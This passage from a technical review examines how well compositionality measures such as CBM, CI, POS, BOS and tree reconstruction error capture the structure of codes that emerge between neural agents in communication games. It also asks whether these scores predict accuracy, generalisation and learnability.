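CBM divides by the number of word uses. Fifteen words can be matched to at most 15 concepts, or 30% of the total, and the score rises a little because the matching favors concepts that happened to be more frequent in the test.

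CI should have a similar limit because it averages over the concepts. For any word $w$, the probabilities $P(c \mid w)$ add up to 1, so each word can add at most 1 to the sum over concepts:

$$\mathrm{CI} \le \frac{\text{number of words}}{\text{number of concepts}}$$

The limit is 0.30 for the GS code and 0.40 for the four-word code, but the published scores are 0.47 and 0.63. The researchers' program seems to have averaged over the distinct words it had selected instead of over all the concepts. Two other results fit this explanation. GS agents with nine words for the ten digits had a CI of 0.947. The limit is 0.90, but an average over nine words, one of which covers two digits, is about 0.94. Agents that used a single word for all 50 QRC concepts had a CI of 0.028, which is above the limit of 0.02 but equal to their CBM. The published CI scores are therefore too high for codes with too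 few words. With the printed formula, the scores of the four-word and 20-word codes would be much further apart than the published 0.63 and 0.67.

The 20-word code has the opposite problem. The choice between synonyms raises the entropy of its words without adding information, which lowers POS to 0.80. AMI averages this entropy with that of the digits, so it loses only about half as much. BOS is lower than POS because it scores each synonym separately. CI and CBM are equal because each word refers to only one digit, so both depend only on how often the sender used a digit's most common word. That share ranged from 52% for the digit 7 to 100% for the digit 1.

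CBM and CI can also rank codes for phrases differently. Of the six sets of agents that described COCO phrases, the QT agents that went through both training stages had the highest CBM, 0.750, but the second-lowest CI, 0.245. Repeated words are one possible reason. If a sender writes "ba ba" for every photograph of a cat and a banana, and CBM counts both uses as matches for "cat", the phrase gets the maximum score although the message has no separate word for the banana. The same message would get a CI of only 0.5, because "ba" indicates the cat and the banana equally well.

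### Accuracy

Whether the scores predict success in the game depends on message length. In *CtD*, the correlation between CBM and accuracy is about 0.98 among the one-word codes and about −0.1 among the codes for phrases, or 0.1 without QRC.

When each message is one word, the receiver can rely on little except the concept that word stands for. A longer message can identify the target in many other ways. GS agents trained only on phrases reached 99% accuracy on THING with a CBM of 0.23 and a CI of 0.04. Conversely, QT agents trained in both stages on SHAPE had a CBM of 0.71 but an accuracy of only 10%, not far above the 5% expected from guessing.

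Photographs show the gap most clearly. Carmeli and colleagues compared codebook agents that saw 20 targets in the second stage with agents that saw only one:

| Dataset | Targets | Distinct messages | Accuracy | AMI | CI | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 20 | 97 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| COCO | 1 | 322 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| SHAPE | 20 | 192 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
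| SHAPE | 1 | 489 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

With a single photograph, the sender can use anything that distinguishes that photograph from others, such as the background. It evidently did, since it produced 322 different messages for 26 phrases. Accuracy rose and all three scores fell. On SHAPE, however, accuracy fell along with the scores, so a less compositional code isn't always more successful. SHAPE's pictures are so simple that there may be little to describe besides the concepts.

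The balance between accuracy and compositionality also depends on when training stops. The codebook agents minimise both their errors in the game and the distance between the sender's internal vectors and the codebook's entries. Carmeli and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest total, but they note that choosing the version with the fewest game errors improves accuracy, while choosing the one with the smallest distance improves compositionality.

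### Generalisation

Many researchers care about compositionality because it should help agents talk about new things. Someone who knows "blue triangle" and "red circle" can understand "blue circle" without having heard it before. Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether compositional codes generalise better.

Their objects had two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 values. The researchers trained the agents on 90% of the possible objects and measured how accurately the receiver reconstructed the remaining 10%, which were new combinations of familiar values. They repeated most settings with ten random starting points and kept only runs with more than 99.9% accuracy in training. For each setting, they compared accuracy on new combinations with POS, BOS and topographic similarity.

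The correlation was significant in only 4 of 141 settings. Testing three measures in each setting made 423 tests, of which seven passed the researchers' 1% threshold. About four would be expected to pass by chance even if there were no link.

This is weaker evidence against a link than it looks. With ten runs, a correlation has to be about 0.8 to pass the threshold, so the tests would usually miss a moderate one. The range of scores among successful codes is more convincing, because it shows that a code can generalize without a high score. In a world with two attributes of 100 values each, codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations had POS scores from 0.02 to 0.72 and BOS scores from 0.03 to 0.4.

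Compositionality may still help agents generalize. Of the codes with a POS above 0.5, 90% had an accuracy above 80% on new combinations, compared with 50% for BOS and 11% for topographic similarity. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that POS is close to a sufficient condition. But these percentages pool all the settings, and the number of possible objects also had a very strong effect on accuracy on new combinations (rank correlation 0.86). A measure that tends to be high when there are few possible objects would do badly in this comparison for that reason alone.

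Accuracy on new combinations depended most on the variety of combinations in training. The researchers trained agents on 10,000 objects from each of three worlds, with 100, 140 and 200 values per attribute, so each value appeared with a smaller share of the others in larger worlds. Accuracy fell from 93% to 67% and then 23%.

Kaszyński found a correlation of 0.43 between POS and accuracy on new combinations across 80 runs of the game with bouncing balls, so POS accounts for about 18% of the variation in accuracy. This doesn't contradict Chaabouni's result, because 80 runs in one setting are enough to detect a correlation of this size reliably, while ten are not. Topographic similarity predicted accuracy as well as POS did.

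However, the link doesn't hold across different designs. When Kaszyński gave a single sender four positions instead of two, accuracy on new combinations rose to 87%, but average POS fell to 0.345. A longer message conveys more about the ball, even if each position mixes friction and elasticity.

The stage of training may also matter. *Information Structure in Mappings* found that a code's regularity correlated strongly with generalisation early in training, but the correlation disappeared once codes were regular enough to generalise reliably. Chaabouni and colleagues looked only at runs that had almost perfected the training task, so they may have measured too late to see the correlation.

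### A test with a rare value

*Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (Auersperger and Pecina, 2022) replies to this line of research by arguing that the usual test is too easy. Holding out a random 10% of the combinations still leaves every value paired with almost every other value in training, so a network can succeed by interpolating between very similar examples. Compositionality should matter more when a value appears in very few contexts during training.

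They therefore changed the world with two attributes of 100 values so that one value, 0, appeared in only three training examples: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The other 196 pairs that contain a 0 formed the hard test. The easy test was a random sample of pairs without a 0, as before. They ran the game 20 times with the original type of network and 20 times with a design that had done well on other tests of systematic generalisation:

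| | Original networks | Modified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, easy test | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy, hard test | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| POS | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| BOS | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.53 | 0.83 |

No run with a low POS or low topographic similarity did well on the hard test, but several runs with high scores failed it. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues found the reverse.

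The scores of the original and modified networks differ much more on the hard test than on the easy one, but the codes may not be the cause, because the networks differ in other ways too. In a control experiment, Auersperger and Pecina trained each agent separately on a perfectly regular code that they had written by hand. The original receiver got only 44% of the hard test right, compared with 100% for the modified one. Reducing the size of the original receiver's network raised its accuracy to 81%. A network can therefore fail the hard test even when the code is perfectly regular, and a design that helps the receiver use a regular code may also make the sender more likely to produce one. A cleaner test would compare codes from the same type of network.

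The scores also need careful interpretation because the researchers calculated them on the hard test. Exactly one of the two values in every pair there is 0, so whether one value is 0 determines whether the other is. Each attribute therefore carries 1 bit of information about the other, which POS subtracts. A perfect code with one position per attribute would score only about 0.77, so the modified networks' average of 0.71 is close to the maximum.

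With 100 words for 200 attribute values, a positional code had to use most words for both attributes, which lowered its BOS. Here, the codes that generalised better had lower BOS, so anyone who measured only BOS would have concluded that compositionality hurts generalisation.

The errors show how a code can have a high POS and still fail. Accuracy on the hard test tended to cluster near 0, 0.5 and 1. The agents usually got the familiar value right but replaced the 0 with some other value, always the same one for a given position. Those that handled 0 correctly in only one of the two positions got half of the pairs right. If the sender confuses 0 with, say, 37, it still uses one word consistently, so POS hardly changes.

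### Describing phrases without practice

The zero-shot agents in *CtD* trained only on single concepts and one-word messages, and then had to describe whole phrases. The table compares them with the two groups that trained on phrases. All the agents used the codebook channel, and none of the test phrases had appeared in training.

| Dataset | Phrases only: accuracy | CBM | Single concepts only: accuracy | CBM | Both stages: accuracy | CBM |
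|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THING | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SHAPE | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MNIST pairs | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

This is the best evidence for a link between a good dictionary and generalisation. Agents with a CBM near 1 could combine their words immediately, and did far better than agents that had trained on phrases but had no such dictionary. On digit pairs, further training lowered accuracy, which Carmeli and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of minimising two quantities at once.

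The researchers gave the codebook sender a lot of help, though. To describe a phrase, it only has to look up two to five entries instead of one, depending on the dataset, and they told it how many, so it didn't have to discover that words can be combined. The result shows that a clean vocabulary is enough if the channel does the combining.

A clean vocabulary also wasn't enough for perfect play on SHAPE, where the zero-shot agents were 18 percentage points less accurate than the agents that went through both stages. One likely reason is that the zero-shot agents' receiver had never had to interpret four words at once.

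Agents using other channels did not need a dictionary either. The GS agents with 99% accuracy on THING were also describing new phrases, and their CBM was not far above chance. Picking a target out of 21 candidates requires less information than reconstructing it, but the reconstruction agents of Chaabouni and colleagues also handled new inputs without high compositionality scores.

Kuciński and colleagues' agents did less well on new combinations. When 4 of the 16 combinations of shape and colour were removed from training, the agents' messages for these objects didn't follow the pattern of the others. Each shape appeared in training with only three colours, and each colour with only three shapes, so the failure fits the finding that variety in training matters most. When the agents were then trained on all the combinations, most of the improvement came within about 50 updates.

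### Ease of learning

Compositional codes have a clearer advantage when new agents have to learn them. Chaabouni and colleagues took pairs of agents that had reached at least 80% accuracy on new combinations in the world with two attributes of 100 values. They kept each sender fixed and trained three new receivers from scratch, then repeated this with two other types of receiver. Learning speed is the area under the curve of training accuracy over time, so a receiver that improves early scores higher. The table shows rank correlations for messages of three words from a vocabulary of 100:

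| New receiver | POS and speed | BOS and speed | POS and accuracy on new combinations | BOS and accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the original | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Same design, a tenth of the size | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Simpler design without memory | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

All of these correlations are significant. Most remained significant with other vocabularies and message lengths, but the correlation was weak or absent for messages of 12 words.

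The scores predict how well a new receiver generalises but not how well the original one did. This may be because the original agents learned together, so the receiver could get used to the sender's irregularities as they arose. A new receiver has to work out the rules of the finished code from examples, which is easier if there are fewer rules.

The experiment doesn't show which kind of structure helps learning, because POS, BOS and topographic similarity predict learning speed almost equally well. This suggests that they ranked these codes in nearly the same order. The experiment didn't include AMI, CBM or CI, so there is no comparable evidence for those three.

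If regular codes are easier to learn, frequent changes of receiver should favour them, and Kaszyński's results are consistent with this. One version of the game trained the sender with three receivers at once and replaced all of them every 40 rounds of training. After 400 rounds, 54% of runs had a POS above 0.4, compared with 20% without replacements. The average POS after 200 rounds was no higher than without replacements, so the effect took time to appear. Having several receivers at once may also explain part of the difference.

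A code that is easy for new agents to learn isn't necessarily easy to translate into human language. In Levy and colleagues' translations into English, quality fell as POS or BOS rose, and on one measure it rose with topographic similarity. The evidence is weak for both POS and BOS, but it is a reason not to treat ease of learning as a substitute for readability.

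## Systematic codes that score low

CBM, CI, POS and BOS measure how far single words or positions each stand for one concept or attribute, which is narrower than compositionality in general. They suit codes in which a message means the intersection of what its words mean. For example, if "ba" means red things and "ki" means triangles, "ba ki" means red triangles.

Much of natural language doesn't combine meanings by intersection. A good cook needn't be a good person, and there is no set of things that "not" refers to. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) call composition by intersection trivial and anything more complex non-trivial. They tested whether seven measures, including CI, POS and BOS, detect the non-trivial kind.

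### Nine hand-built codes

Most of the codes describe objects with 25 colours and 25 shapes. One is a fixed-order code with a separate word for each concept, and two have no structure. The other six follow rules:

- The order-sensitive code uses the same words for both attributes. For example, "d" means blue in first position and square in second.
- The negation code has only two shapes and a word for one of them. "Ax" is a blue box and "a!x" is a blue circle, literally "blue not-box".
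- In the context-sensitive code, the sender also learns whether the colour, the shape or both matter. For a blue square it writes "e", "c" or "ec" accordingly.
- The rotated code numbers the colours and shapes. The first word gives the difference between the two numbers and the second word gives their sum, much as one could locate a square on a chessboard by its two diagonals instead of its row and column.
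- The entangled code also uses the difference and the sum, but the numbers start again from 0 when they pass a maximum, like the hours on a clock.
- The diagonal code uses the sum as its first word and a second word to settle which object with that sum is meant.

CI, POS, BOS and topographic similarity gave good scores only to the simplest of these codes, such as the negation and order-sensitive ones. So did conflict count, which counts exceptions to a one-to-one pairing of words and concepts. The sixth measure, the accuracy of a new receiver on objects left out of its training, was low for every rule-based code except the order-sensitive one. Only the seventh, tree reconstruction error, gave all six codes good scores.

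The study didn't include AMI or CBM, but one can calculate all five scores from their formulas. The table assumes 25 values per attribute (two shapes for negation), plain frequencies for CI, and only colours and shapes as concepts. The rotated and entangled codes have separate words for each position, and the entangled code wraps round after 25 numbers.

| Code | AMI | CBM | CI | POS | BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
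| Order-sensitive | 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1 | 0 |
| Negation | 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Context-sensitive | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Rotated | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Entangled | 1 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The negation code scores well because it tests negation only weakly. There are only two shapes, so "!" occurs with every circle and with nothing else, and a dictionary can list it as the word for circle.

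A dictionary decodes every message in the context-sensitive code, but the code loses points because the labels include "blue" even when the sender needed to mention only the shape. Labelling each input with only the concepts the sender should convey would raise AMI, CBM and CI to 1.

The low scores for the rotated and entangled codes are a more serious failure. Both codes follow a rule that fits in one sentence, but their scores resemble those of a code without structure. The entangled code is a pair of orthogonal Latin squares, like the holistic code in the toy world.

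### Tree reconstruction error

Tree reconstruction error (TRE) measures how well one can predict the messages from the concepts, given an assumption about how concepts combine. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, defines it in four steps:

1. Label each input with its concepts and how they are grouped, for example (blue, circle). Complex inputs can have groups within groups, which form a tree.
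2. Choose a composition function, which turns the representations of two parts into a representation of the whole, and a way to measure the distance between two messages.
3. Give every concept a representation, and adjust these until the composed messages are as close as possible to the real ones.
4. Average the distance that remains. This is the TRE, and 0 means that the chosen function reproduces every message exactly.

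In the toy world, the composition function could put one word for the colour before one word for the shape, and the distance could be the number of wrong words:

| Code | Wrong words per two-word message |
|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0 |
| Varying order | 1 |
| Holistic | 1.5 |
| Merged words | 0 |
| Synonyms | 1 |

The error for the varying-order code falls to 0 if the distance ignores word order. The merged-words code gets a perfect result because TRE measures only how well the concepts predict the message. A sender that always wrote "ba ka" would also get a perfect result, so TRE should be used with another measure, such as AMI or game accuracy.

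Korbak and colleagues used a more flexible function. It applies a linear transformation to each concept's vector and adds the results to get a score for every possible word in every position. The highest-scoring word in each position is the prediction. A word can therefore get part of its score from the colour and part from the shape.

This is enough for the rotated code. Let colour $c$ give word number $k$ a score of $2kc - k^2/2$, and let shape $s$ give it $2ks - k^2/2$. The total is

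$$2k(c+s) - k^2 = (c+s)^2 - \big(k-(c+s)\big)^2,$$

which is highest when $k = c+s$. For colour 3 and shape 4, words 6, 7 and 8 score 48, 49 and 48, so the function correctly predicts word 7.

The same function fails if the numbers wrap round so that every word occurs exactly once with every colour and once with every shape. Neither colour nor shape alone then helps predict the word, and the function can do no better than chance. In the five-by-five examples that Korbak and colleagues print, the numbers never wrap, and the entangled and rotated codes differ only in their letters. TRE's success with the entangled code probably depends on the numbers not wrapping.

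### When any code counts as compositional

A more powerful composition function would handle wrap-around arithmetic, but it could also make the measure meaningless. Andreas proved that if every input has its own label, some composition function brings the error to 0. The function can define the combination of "blue" and "circle" as whatever message the sender uses for a blue circle. Korbak and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced the linear function with a small neural network. The error was low even for the random and holistic codes, while the context-sensitive code scored badly.

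The objection also applies to the usual definition of compositionality. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, call that definition "so general as to be vacuous" for their purposes, because even their entangled code satisfies it. They instead use naïve compositionality, which requires each symbol to refer to one input element regardless of the symbols around it.

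Another remedy is to require the rule to be short. Zadrozny's *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* considers 1,000 English-like phrases made of a verb and a noun, of which only "kick bucket" is an idiom. A lookup table makes the whole set formally compositional, including the idiom, but it takes about 30,000 symbols, compared with 18,000 for a list of the phrases and their meanings. A grammar with a general rule and separate entries for the idiom takes fewer than 300, so the general rule captures a real pattern in the phrases.

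*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) expresses this idea as the ratio of the complexity of the representations to the complexity of the rule that builds them from their parts. The entangled code should score high on this ratio, since its rule is so short. In practice, one can only estimate these complexities.

### An object written as a number

Arithmetic codes also occur in practice. The frozen language models whose letter-block code scored 0.853 on POS also played a game whose messages were too short for letter blocks. Anand and colleagues used objects of three letters from an alphabet of six, and messages of eight binary symbols. Three letter blocks would need nine symbols, three for each letter. But a code for the whole object fits, because there are 256 possible messages and only 216 objects.

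The solution is a place-value code, which treats the letters as digits of a number in base 6 and writes that number in binary. In the models' code, k is 3, b is 5 and q is 4, so "kbq" is

$$3 \times 36 + 5 \times 6 + 4 = 142.$$

In binary this is 10001110, which the sender writes as "wpppwwwp". Anyone who knows the rule can encode and decode objects they have never seen. But even a perfect code of this kind scores low on POS, because changing one letter can change symbols throughout the message and most positions depend on several letters. The last position depends only on the last letter, because 36 and 6 are even and so only that letter determines whether the number is odd. Topographic similarity is also low for a perfect code, at 0.183.

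Anand and colleagues therefore wrote a measure for this rule. It tries eight ways of reading the code, since the object and the message can each run in either direction and either symbol can stand for 1. For each reading, it finds the digits that best fit the letters, allows for a constant difference between the object's number and the message's number, and counts the objects whose number matches their message. The score is the highest share of matches among the eight readings. A code that scores low may still follow some other rule. Several objects can also share a message even when the score is high.

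After the researchers added a penalty for reusing messages, the sender adopted the rule in four of seven attempts. The average fit was 0.94 in those four and 0.06 in the others. When one model rewrote the receiver's prompts, the receiver identified only 14% of new objects on average in nine of ten runs and 88% in the tenth. Guessing would give 5%. When a different model rewrote the prompts, all four runs succeeded, with an average of 87%.

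In one of the unsuccessful runs, the receiver's prompt split the message into groups of three, three and two symbols, to be read as one letter each. This is the assumption behind POS, and it was just as misleading for the receiver.

### Concepts spelled with several symbols

Sometimes each concept does have its own expression, but the expression is longer than one symbol. Scoring individual symbols is then like looking for the meaning of "c" in "cat". *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* presents an algorithm that looks for the longer units. It treats every run of consecutive symbols as a possible form and every set of concepts as a possible meaning, then repeats three steps:

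1. Calculate the mutual information between the presence of each form and the presence of each meaning.
2. Add the pair with the highest value to the inventory.
3. Remove that pair from the messages and phrases where it occurs.

In a code for pictures of shapes, the algorithm found that "7, 7" meant "not blue" and "6, 12, 6, 12" meant "green or yellow". On artificial codes whose forms were known in advance, it did much better than IBM Model 1, the translation model behind CI. It did worst with small datasets, overlapping forms and non-compositional codes.

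The resulting inventory has several measurable properties. Synonymy is the uncertainty about the form given the meaning, and polysemy is the reverse. The table compares a game with lists of four attributes and the three games that Mu and Goodman designed:

| Game | Pairs | Symbols per form | Concepts per meaning | Synonymy (bits) | Polysemy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute lists | 223 | 3.07 | 1.37 | 1.52 | 0.58 |
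| Shapes, reference | 1,124 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 2.99 | 1.64 |
| Shapes, set reference | 396 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.74 |
| Shapes, concept | 351 | 1.89 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

With attribute lists, the average form is about three symbols long, so a metric that scores single symbols would mostly be scoring fragments of forms. The paper also treats the small number of concepts per meaning as a sign of compositionality, since a holistic code would need forms that express several concepts at once.

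That number is hard to interpret on its own, though. It is closest to 1 in the reference game, where topographic similarity is only 0.04 and the inventory is by far the largest. The attribute lists involve 16 concepts and 256 possible objects, so an inventory of 223 pairs is almost as long as a list with a separate entry for each object. Many of the rarer pairs may be accidental, because the algorithm can keep adding pairs until it runs out of forms or meanings.

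One form can also interrupt another or merge with it. In "sang", the vowel that marks the past tense sits inside the root, and the Spanish ending "-amos" expresses first person, plural and present tense together. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* studies both in codes that have too few characters to give each attribute value its own.

One test for merged forms treats two attributes as one and recalculates topographic similarity. This raised the score from 0.24 to about 0.41 in an artificial code with merged forms, and lowered it by 0.24 in one that strung its forms together. When agents were trained on 42 "roots", two "tenses" and three "persons", treating tense and person as one attribute gave the best result in six of eight codes, much as human languages merge grammatical markers more readily than roots. But the average change was close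 to 0, so the codes merged forms only to a limited extent.

The artificial codes also show that a code with a low BOS can be learned quickly. The code that concatenated its forms scored 0.08 on BOS for single characters, but a new receiver learned it to 99% accuracy in about five passes through the data.

The code at the other extreme gives every attribute value a string as long as the whole message. The sender adds these strings character by character, with wrap-around. This code had a topographic similarity of 0.000 and a BOS of 0.001, and receivers didn't learn it in 100 passes. It looked random by almost every measure. TRE would recover the rule exactly, but only if someone thought to try wrap-around addition as the composition function.

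### Variation and absence of structure

A code can also score low because it is irregular in the ways natural languages are. *Information Structure in Mappings* argues that researchers have mistaken variation for a lack of compositionality. English has several words for "love" and several meanings for "bank", and it fuses "go" with the past tense in "went". Basque allows several word orders for the same sentence. People can still combine words in these languages into sentences that others understand.

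The thesis measures four kinds of variation on a scale from 0 to 1: synonymy, homonymy, freedom of word order, and entanglement, which is high when the same positions encode several roles. The agents described 15,625 events, each with a subject, a verb and an object, in messages of up to six characters. The test used new combinations chosen to differ systematically from those in training:

| Network size | Accuracy on new combinations | Average variation | POS |
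|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 73% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Medium | 82% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Large | 81% | 0.69 | 0.08 |

A perfectly regular code would have a variation of 0.03, and a random one would have 0.99. The large networks have the lowest POS by far but generalise about as well as the medium ones. According to the thesis, the receiver could not reliably interpret thousands of new messages if the large networks' messages were arbitrary.

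This is a good argument against calling the codes holistic, but it doesn't show that they consist of words with ordinary variation, because an arithmetic code can generalise too. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) also objects that the four measures assume each meaning is expressed entirely in a single position. A perfectly regular code with three-character forms could therefore look highly variable.

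### Telling a complex code from a holistic one

If CBM, CI, POS and BOS are all low, the code probably has no simple dictionary of single words and no position reserved for one attribute. If AMI is high despite these low scores, the messages are consistent, but they could follow a complex rule or no rule at all.

Testing new combinations is the most direct way to find out. Nobody can work out the message for a new object from an arbitrary list, so accuracy well above what guessing and elimination allow is evidence of a rule. Failure is much weaker evidence, because the receiver may be unable to learn the rule. Kharitonov and Baroni gave receivers hand-written codes for objects with two attributes of 31 values. The receivers' accuracy on new objects depended on what they had to report:

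| Code | Report both attributes | Report their difference and sum |
|---|---|---|
| One word per attribute | 97% | 6% |
| Entangled | 8–10% | 97% |

The place-value code gave a similar result. When Anand and colleagues provided an unoptimised receiver with the sender's rule, its accuracy rose from 6% to 97%. The receiver had been able to apply the rule but hadn't learned it. A fair test should therefore include several types of receiver.

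Success with new objects also doesn't show that the rule involves the labelled concepts. For example, if the messages about QR codes depend on the black and white squares, the code could work for new pictures without any expression for "red" or "circle".

Morpheme induction and TRE test for a rule about the concepts themselves. Morpheme induction is better if a concept may be expressed by several symbols. If the code is systematic, the inventory of morphemes should be much smaller than the list of phrases, and smaller than the inventory found after shuffling the messages across phrases. TRE is better if several concepts jointly determine each symbol, provided researchers fit it on some objects and measure the error on others. This separation is needed because a flexible composition function can memorise a holistic code, although it can't predict messages it hasn't seen.
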